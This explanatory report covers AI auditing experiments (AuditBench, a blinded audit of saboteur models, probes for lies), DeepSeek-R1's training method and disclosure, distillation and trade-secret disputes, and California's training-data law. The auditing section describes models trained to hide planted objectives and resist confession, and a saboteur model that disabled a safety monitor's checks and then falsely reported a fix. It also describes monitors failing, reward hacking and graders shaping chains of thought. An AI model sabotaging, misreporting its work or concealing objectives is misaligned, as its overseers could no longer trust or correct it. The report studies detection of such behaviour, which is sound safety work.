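| What the auditor could use | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
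|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and a safety test adapted to the data | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole data set and a tool for running code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

Questions alone were almost useless, while the training data alone gave a fairly good ranking. Some of the harmful models misbehaved only in response to particular kinds of input, and the auditor could use the data to decide which inputs to try. The data therefore helped partly by improving the questions. An unadapted safety test, used with the data and questions, detected 35.6% of the harmful models at the 1% threshold, compared with 47.7% for the adapted test.

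Reading a few examples was not always enough, and the auditor found one harmful model only with summaries of the whole data set. With more tools, the auditor also became more suspicious of benign models, because a persistent auditor can find lapses in almost any model. This may be why it ranked the models less well when it could both read the data and question the models than when it could only read the data.

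A single audit can change the detection rates greatly. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows one false alarm. With all the tools, detection was 6.2% when the threshold allowed no false alarms and 56.2% when it allowed one. AUROC depends less on any single audit, but it still comes from only 13 models. The task was also easier in one respect than auditing a new commercial model, because Egler and colleagues assumed that the model had been harmless before the customer's training and gave the auditor all the data that could have changed it.

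An auditor who lacks the training data can sometimes use the model's weights instead. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than methods that relied on questions. A developer that gives an auditor both sets of weights may therefore reveal something about the data it is withholding, at least when the training was narrow.

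### A larger test with 56 models

AuditBench addresses the problem of relying on one model by providing 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly released model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include inventing citations, promoting itself and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri's team made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, one more effective than the other. Some versions learned from invented documents describing the behaviour, an approach inspired by the Marks experiment, and others from conversations demonstrating it.

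An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set, for a total of 896 runs per set.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool had the model continue plain text without the usual chat format, using many different openings supplied by a second AI model. Without the second model, the agent did no better than with chat alone, partly because it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

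Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity did worse overall. On models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sheshadri's team found that noisy tools can make an agent pursue false leads when it should be exploring. A more capable auditor might ignore the noise, so these figures don't show that access to a model's internals is worthless.

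How the researchers had trained a model mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

None of the agents had access to the training data, so AuditBench can't show whether such access still makes the difference it made in 2025. But the best question-based tools seem to work partly by recovering information about that data. Text completion did best on models that had learned from documents, finding the behaviour in more than 80% of runs. Another tool had the model write the user's next message. When the planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, the model wrote messages from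 users who claimed to work at Anthropic. From these, the agent could tell what to test, and it found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. An auditor with the training data could have looked for such clues directly.

### An audit of models that did not hide

An auditor may need less information when a model doesn't try to hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this on three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. An automated system produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations, and a human researcher reviewed the results without knowing which models were which.

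The researcher classified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. The transcripts contained direct evidence of sabotage. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled the monitor's checks and then reported that it had fixed the problem.

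The automated system alone would have missed two of the three saboteurs. It had flagged their sabotage in individual transcripts but lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and wrote a summary. The human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. In this case, examining the available information more closely achieved what access to the training data might have.

The auditor benefited from information that a public user might not have. The automated system could read the models' private reasoning, and its tests resembled Anthropic's internal work, where the saboteurs misbehaved most. Treutlein and colleagues concluded from separate measurements that such models would be hard to distinguish from benign ones without data from the relevant setting. They also expected the task to be much harder if a model made only small errors that looked like honest mistakes.

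### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho asked whether an auditor with limited access to a model could compensate with more data or computing power. By "data" they meant how many model queries or responses the auditor could use. They did not study access to training data.

Their method treats an audit as a prediction problem. A small neural network, called a probe, receives information from the model and tries to answer the auditor's question. Its resources are

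r = (ℓ, n, p),

where ℓ is the depth of access to the model, n is the number of queries or responses, and p is the number of parameters in the probe. At the lowest level of access the probe sees only the model's output. It then gets the numerical scores behind the output, followed by the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of its computation. The researchers trained probes at many combinations of ℓ, n and p and recorded the best performance at each, P(r). If two combinations give the same P(r), one with deep access and few queries and the other with shallow access and many, then the auditor can trade one resource for the other.

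The value of access depended on the question:

- **Fairness.** The probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. The question concerns average outputs, so the outputs already contain the answer.
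- **Honest reporting.** The probe judged whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query, using 1,500 small classifiers. With the final prediction alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. The numerical scores added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05.
- **Lying.** The probe judged whether replies from four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies. Access to one hidden layer added 0.13 to AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, AUROC was 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 achieved with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it was 0.98.

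The lie detectors performed much worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. With full access and the most transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the training kind to 0.67 on others. More transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probe learned details specific to the training kind.

These results are stronger evidence that different questions need different access than they are for the exact exchange rates. Two of the three tasks used artificial classifiers with five inputs. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs, selected on the test data, and a real auditor couldn't know in advance which run would be best. Every probe learned from examples with known answers. Someone looking for an unknown objective has no such examples, so the Marks game is a different and harder problem. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to weights, training data, internal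 documents and logs.

### The 2024 argument against query-only audits

The debate about access is older than all these experiments. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means an auditor can send inputs to a model and see its outputs but can't look inside it.

Tlaie and Farrell made a similar case the following year in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025). They compared black-box testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. Because a model may behave differently across more settings than an auditor can test, they argued that inspecting its internals could reveal harmful capabilities in any setting. They also wanted auditors to know where the training data came from. They described an intermediate option, de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any analysis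 on a model but can't copy its weights. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, discussed in a later section, also covers access levels.

For some audits, the experiments support the 2024 claim that black-box access is insufficient. Black-box access failed in the Marks game, and Sheshadri's team report that it also failed in a 2025 game about models that deliberately underperform. In the honest-reporting test, no number of final predictions could reveal a substituted response. But the claim is too strong for other questions, since an auditor can measure average fairness from outputs, and Treutlein's auditor caught three saboteurs mainly by reading transcripts.

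Less evidence supports the idea that a model's internals reveal risks in every setting. The interpretability tools in AuditBench helped with some models and hindered with others, and lie detectors that used hidden layers did badly on new kinds of lie. Results from these tools also depend on the setting and on how the developer trained the model, which is a reason to give auditors some information about training even when they have access to the weights.

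### The least information for each question

The experiments suggest different minimums for different questions, though none amounts to a guarantee.

| Auditor's question | Least information with experimental support | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Outputs from enough queries | Tests used small artificial models |
| Does the model openly sabotage its developer? | Transcripts from realistic tasks, with a person to read them | Three saboteurs, none of which had learned to hide |
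| Is a reply a lie of a known kind? | Labelled transcripts and one hidden layer | Performance falls on other kinds of lie |
| Did a developer report the model's real response? | Numerical scores, and preferably hidden layers | Tests used small artificial models |
| Did a particular data set make the model harmful? | The data set and the ability to question the model | The best tools still missed 44% of cases at the 1% threshold |
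| Does the model have an unknown, concealed objective? | No established minimum; weights and training data together have worked | One model in the direct comparison |

Even when training data helps an audit, the auditor may not need a copy. Anthropic's agents searched the data for relevant passages, and a developer could offer a similar search on its own computers. The auditor would still see some sensitive text, but not the full data set or a training recipe. But the auditor would have to trust that the search covered all the data, and verifying that is a separate problem.

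Searching a commercial model's training data would also be harder. Each AuditBench model learned its behaviour from 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents, a tiny amount compared with the text used in pretraining. If an objective developed during RL, there might be no document describing it, and the RL records would probably be more useful.

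## DeepSeek-R1 and how training methods spread

The auditing experiments give some idea of how useful information about training is to a safety reviewer. Competitors want this information too, for other reasons. The clearest example is the method for training reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to build one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which achieved similar scores, and published most of its method.

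### OpenAI's announcement of o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's abilities to a large-scale RL algorithm that taught it to use its chain of thought productively. It does not name the algorithm or describe the rewards, the training problems or the settings. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024) describes the training in similarly general terms.

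Even this short account helped rivals. OpenAI published a chart in which o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose smoothly with more RL and with more computation per answer. Other companies therefore knew that the approach worked and that spending more on it would probably improve the results, though they still had to work out the details.

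OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary. It gave several reasons, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought for signs of manipulation. Hiding the text made distillation harder, because a rival could collect o1's answers but not the reasoning that led to them.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. The original abstract of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) claimed performance comparable to a December 2024 version of o1. The table compares R1's scores with those OpenAI published in September 2024. It also includes R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained with RL alone after pretraining.

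| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 44.6% | 74.4% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 73.3% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human programmers | 62 | 89 | 80.4 | 96.3 |

Each company ran its own tests, so small differences mean little. R1's advantage over o1 on the AIME, a 15-problem exam, is less than one problem.

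In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. They gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct results and for putting its reasoning in the required format. They gave it no examples of good reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its chains of thought grew longer although they did not reward length.

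### The scoring rule

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers with one another. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a grader gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

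Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only one is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is

√[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4] ≈ 0.433.

The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The table gives the results for other groups of four.

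| Correct answers | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 | No signal | No signal |

The algorithm also limits the size of each change to the model and penalises the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

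An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model of about the same size to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computing power. The formula itself was not secret when OpenAI announced o1, because DeepSeek's researchers had published it seven months earlier, in February 2024.

### What the formula leaves out

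An engineer could easily memorise the scoring rule and take it to another company, but the rule is useless without suitable problems. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek generated 16 answers per question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would fail all 16 attempts in about 85% of groups (0.99¹⁶). The developer therefore needs many problems that are hard for its own model but that the model sometimes solves, and a reliable way to check the answers.

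Guo and colleagues list 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 8,000 software bugs to repair, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic problems. They left out mathematical proofs because proofs are difficult to check automatically. They describe these collections in some detail but did not release them.

Some of the preparation would be difficult to repeat from memory. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming competition sites. Neither site publishes its test cases, so DeepSeek had one of its earlier models write programs to generate candidate tests. It discarded tests that rejected correct solutions and, from the rest, selected those that exposed errors in faulty ones. Someone who knew only that DeepSeek "used programming problems" would have to redo this work.

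A method's results also depend on its settings. In one comparison, PPO performed considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its default value of 0.95, but nearly as well with that setting at 1.0. A company that tried only the default might have abandoned a workable method.

The order of the training stages also matters. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 by alternating fine-tuning with RL and reported scores for each intermediate version. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

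| Version | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | RL on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The first fine-tuning stage lowered the model's AIME score by almost 19 points, but reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. A rival who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the approach had failed. The later fine-tuning stage used about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

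The paper still falls somewhat short of a complete recipe. DeepSeek reports that it trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, or 1.6 passes through the data. Those figures imply about 208,000 distinct questions, yet the paper lists only about 88,000 reasoning questions. The list may describe R1's data rather than R1-Zero's, but a team trying to repeat the work can't tell.

### What safety reviewers learned

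DeepSeek disclosed which of R1's graders evaluated the chain of thought, something Anthropic and OpenAI had to investigate in their own training. R1's helpfulness grader evaluated only the final answer, but its safety grader evaluated the whole response, including the reasoning. R1 therefore had an incentive to keep harmful content out of its chain of thought. Another reward favoured reasoning written in a single language.

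OpenAI had stated the opposite policy in its o1 announcement. It said it could not train compliance with its policies or user preferences onto the chain of thought, because monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered. OpenAI made this statement without publishing any of o1's training method.

DeepSeek's paper also warns about reward hacking. The company avoided neural-network graders for reasoning tasks because models had learned to exploit them during long training runs. It used such graders for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. This information can help other developers avoid the same problem, but it also helps them build more capable models.

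### Peer review

*Nature* published a revised version of the paper on 17 September 2025. Eight outside referees had reviewed it, and in response to their questions DeepSeek added technical details and information about the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

The revised version added figures for cost and hardware, which the January paper had not given. It put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, using 512 Nvidia H800 chips, as heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reported. This covers only the stages that turned the base model into R1. DeepSeek had spent around $6 million on the base model itself. The extra training was affordable for a team that already had a strong base model.

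The referees also asked whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not trained R1 by copying reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so R1's base model may have learned from them indirectly. Lewis Tunstall, a referee at the AI company Hugging Face, could not be certain the denial was true, but he thought other groups' results showed that RL alone could produce this level of performance.

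Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", allowing others to verify and improve the algorithms (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). That is a fair description of the algorithms but too generous for the whole project. A critic objected in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* (Springer Nature Research Communities) that the opaque training data made the work difficult to reproduce. Peer review improved the public account but did not give outsiders the materials needed to check it fully.

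### The replications

Other researchers began repeating parts of the work within days. On 24 January 2025, Jiayi Pan of the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero, which used a similar method to teach a small model a number puzzle for less than $30 of computing. Four days later, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had withheld.

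The most informative replication came in March 2025, when Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale*. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an openly released model with 32 billion parameters, and the trained model scored only 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% from RL on the same model. After changing the algorithm and how it handled data, Yu's team reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. One change was to skip questions on which every answer earned the same reward.

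The gap between 30% and 47% roughly measures how much the published formula left out. It was substantial, but a well-equipped team closed it in about two months. The comparison used a much smaller model than R1, and it doesn't show how long a team with less computing power or experience would have taken. Yu and colleagues then released their code and data, which removed much of the difficulty for other teams.

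Publication also let outsiders find weaknesses in the method. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. If one answer in 16 is correct, the division multiplies each adjustment by about 4.1, compared with 2 if half are correct. They proposed removing the division.

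Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way. This is an expert's impression, and some of that work would probably have happened without DeepSeek.

### Independent discovery

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, within days of R1, so Moonshot could not have relied on DeepSeek's paper. Both models learned to improve their reasoning through reinforcement learning, an approach that o1 pioneered, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*.

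Both companies made their discoveries without OpenAI's recipe, but they knew from its announcement what to look for. They also built on published research, including earlier RL algorithms and studies of chains of thought. Secrecy about the remaining details delayed them by a few months at most. It may have delayed less experienced groups for longer, and those groups gained the most from DeepSeek's paper.

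### Distillation

A company can use distillation to gain some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer trained it. DeepSeek showed how effective this can be by distilling R1 into smaller open models. The version based on Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, far above the 47% that DeepSeek achieved with RL on the same base model, so R1's outputs were more useful than its method to a team with a small model.

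On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The alleged requests covered reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against marking schemes, which would have supplied rewards for DeepSeek's RL.

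In a memo to a US congressional committee that month, OpenAI similarly claimed that DeepSeek was still trying to distil leading American models and was evading restrictions on access. Both companies' claims remain allegations by competitors. The companies hold the account records, and outsiders can't check how they linked the accounts to particular developers or how much the exchanges improved any model. Anthropic acknowledged that developers commonly and legitimately distil their own models, but it objected to the fraudulent accounts and the breach of its terms of service.

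Secrecy about training methods offers little protection against distillation, because the copier needs only the model's outputs. Hiding the raw chain of thought and placing limits on accounts both help. If anything, better protection for methods would make distillation more attractive to competitors who can't obtain them.

### Former employees and trade secrets

Engineers who change jobs take their experience with them, including knowledge of which experiments failed, even if they copy no files. The law has difficulty separating an engineer's general skill from an employer's secrets.

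xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in 2025 after eight engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession. It alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. The disputed information concerned the development of xAI's model Grok and advanced training techniques, according to Konduparty (2026).

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise its complaint. California courts don't assume that an employee in a similar new job will inevitably use a former employer's secrets. According to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026), xAI had to show that OpenAI itself had acquired, disclosed or used the secrets, not just that former xAI employees possessed them.

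On 15 June Lin also dismissed the revised complaint, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). She found xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to take trade secrets, and she barred xAI from filing the same claims again. OpenAI denied the allegations and said Li had never worked for the company. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

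xAI had also sued an engineer who intended to join OpenAI in a separate action, which Bloomberg Law mentioned in *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The rulings in OpenAI's favour did not decide that case. They also did not establish that nobody had taken anything from xAI. They show how hard it is for a company to hold a competitor responsible when a former employee may have taken its methods.

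### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was convicted of theft. Prosecutors said at trial that he copied more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account over about a year, while building connections with technology companies in China. He founded one of them, Zhisuan, in 2023. A company document quoted in the indictment proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

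In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

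Ding's seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000.

Ding's files described the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models, not how to train a particular model. An engineer who leaves a company can remember a scoring rule but not the design of a system with thousands of chips, which may be why Ding needed hundreds of files. A company with the files would still have had to build the system, and the convictions don't establish that Zhisuan did.

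### How much time secrecy buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about four months. The gap between the announcement of o1 and the release of R1 was similar, at 130 days. Neither figure is a precise measure of how long secrecy keeps a developer ahead.

The lag between open and closed models measures a difference in capability. It doesn't measure how far public knowledge of training methods trails private knowledge, because a developer that releases a model's weights can still keep its training method secret, as DeepSeek partly did and many others do.

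Several other causes affect the lag. Companies that release open models may have fewer chips, which would leave them behind even if they knew every method. Distillation can shorten the lag without revealing any method. The measured lag may also understate the real difference in ability, because a closed developer may test a model privately for months before announcing it, while an open developer may release one as soon as it performs well on popular tests.

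A better test would compare two similar teams with the same chips, data and base model, only one of which knew the secret method. The DAPO experiment is closer to that test than the lag is. The DAPO team started from the public formula and took about two months after R1's release to surpass DeepSeek's result on the same base model. But the team knew the target score, had experienced staff and could read DeepSeek's paper. A method whose existence nobody has announced could stay secret much longer.

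The cases suggest that secrecy about reasoning models gave OpenAI a lead of a few months over strong competitors and probably a longer one over weaker ones. Measured from when OpenAI discovered the method, the lead was longer than 130 days, since the company had to develop o1 before announcing it. Other techniques may be harder to guess. A later section's proposal to publish most AI research depends on broader estimates of how much leaks under different rules.

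### US export rules

The US Export Administration Regulations treat publication and private disclosure differently. The regulations generally do not cover information that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution, or the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish and have not agreed to keep confidential. Anyone can therefore discuss DeepSeek's paper with a foreign colleague without an export licence.

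Sending unpublished technology abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Whether an export requires a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and identity, and the intended use. The deemed-export rule does not cover releases to permanent residents of the United States. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, before the thefts, so Google would not have needed a deemed-export licence to give him the same files at work.

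The regulations have specific entries for technology used to design or produce advanced chips and certain computers, but no comparable general entry for methods of training language models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it did not cover training methods as such. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

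An unpublished method for training an ordinary commercial model therefore appears to fall into a residual category, called EAR99, that seldom requires a licence. However, a developer generally needs a licence to send even EAR99 technology to a company on the department's Entity List. The department added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu to that list in January 2025. Other rules restrict assistance to weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence, and methods designed specifically for a military system may fall under stricter controls.

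Under these rules, publishing some information to the whole world is legally simpler than showing it confidentially to one foreign evaluator. That makes sense if the aim is to protect public science, but the legal category is a poor guide to the danger. A widely available paper can spread a technique further than a review like METR's, conducted under a confidentiality agreement.

### When publication helps attackers

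Nick Bostrom examined the long-term effects of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought more openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, because more people could use and improve the technology. He also thought openness about safety techniques and goals would probably help in the long term.

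Bostrom was more worried about openness about science and source code, and possibly capabilities. If publication keeps competitors close together, a leading developer can't pause to make its system safer without losing its lead. But openness could also stop one small group from monopolising the technology. He therefore did not recommend secrecy in general, and his conclusion depends on how likely the leader is to use its advantage well.

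R1 partly fits this account. Heise online reported that its release caused crisis meetings among competitors and a fall in Nvidia's share price. But DeepSeek released a strong model as well as a method, and it's unclear from the reaction which of them increased the pressure. A lead also doesn't guarantee more safety work, because a developer with a four-month advantage could use the time to build its next model instead of testing.

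Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe consider misuse more directly in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They ask whether publishing a piece of research helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps those trying to prevent it. Several conditions affect the answer:

- Attackers gain less if they would soon have discovered the information anyway, and more if they have the skills and resources to use it.
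- Defenders gain more if they would otherwise have missed the problem and can develop a solution.
- A solution helps only if people can put it into use widely enough and soon enough.

Computer-security researchers often publish software vulnerabilities because a company can fix them and distribute an update. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research works the same way. If a paper makes it easier to generate convincing propaganda, for example, no update can remove society's vulnerability to it.

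Their conditions distinguish the kinds of information in DeepSeek's paper better than a general argument for or against openness does. The GRPO formula was already public, so repeating it gave attackers almost nothing. The account of how to combine it with data and several stages of training gave more help to people who could afford the chips. But R1's weights were also available, and an attacker without a training team could modify those. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning could compromise the model's safety protections. Publishing the weights probably helped unskilled attackers more than publishing the method did, while the method mattered more to teams that wanted to go beyond R1.

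By the same test, the case for disclosing the facts about graders is much stronger. Knowing that R1's safety grader read the chain of thought gives an attacker little new capability, but it gives anyone monitoring the model a reason to rely less on what it writes. The problem also has practical remedies, since monitors can pay more attention to the model's actions and developers can hide the reasoning from graders in future training. The case for disclosure would be much weaker for a secret technique that sharply reduced the cost of a dangerous capability, especially if rivals were unlikely to find it soon and defenders had no remedy.

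## xAI's lawsuit and disclosure laws in American states

DeepSeek published most of R1's training method by choice. California now requires developers of generative AI to publish some information about how they train it. xAI has sued Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, to block enforcement, arguing that the requirement would destroy its trade secrets. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, concerns only training data, but the courts' reasoning will affect any later law requiring developers to publish their training methods.

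### What AB 2013 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system that Californians can use, and it reaches back to systems released since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The summary has to cover at least twelve topics, which fall into three groups:

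- where the data came from: its sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it;
- what the data contains: the types and approximate number of data points, and whether they include intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- how the developer used it: how the data serves the system's purpose, how and why the developer cleaned or modified it, when the developer first used it, and whether the developer generated synthetic data.

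California's law exempts systems used only for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. It also has no enforcement provision, so the attorney general would have to act under the state's general law against unfair competition, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The European Union also requires a public summary of training content.

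AB 2013 requires much less than disclosure of a training method. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting California, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology compares the law's required summary to an ingredient label and points out that developers can keep their datasets, algorithms and source code private. A developer could comply fully without disclosing its training algorithm, its rewards, the order of its training stages or whether its graders had seen the model's chain of thought.

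The items on cleaning and synthetic data come closest to requiring disclosure of the training method. A developer that trained on another model's outputs would presumably have to report using synthetic data, although that item doesn't require naming the other model. The law may also cover data used in RL. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes RL as typically involving a smaller, higher-quality training dataset, which makes it hard to argue that the law covers only pretraining.

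OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries to comply. xAI published what it called a "high-level, limited disclosure" as a precaution, and warned the court that California might find it insufficient. The source xAI cited for that disclosure was its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. Even brief summaries add information, because in the 2025 Transparency Index none of the three companies had scored any points for describing the properties of its data.

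The summaries are of limited use to someone with a specific question. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok learned from one of her drawings. A summary may tell her which source to check and when xAI collected the data, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

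### The claim that California is taking property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. A company that challenges a disclosure law on this ground must therefore show that it has a trade secret and that the law would force it to reveal that secret.

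xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. Its lawyers gave the example of a developer that trains a model on legal documents from a less obvious source than the courts' own websites. If rivals learned of the source, they could obtain the same data. To show that it protects such information, xAI described confidentiality agreements, simulated security breaches and rules that limit each employee's access to the datasets a project needs.

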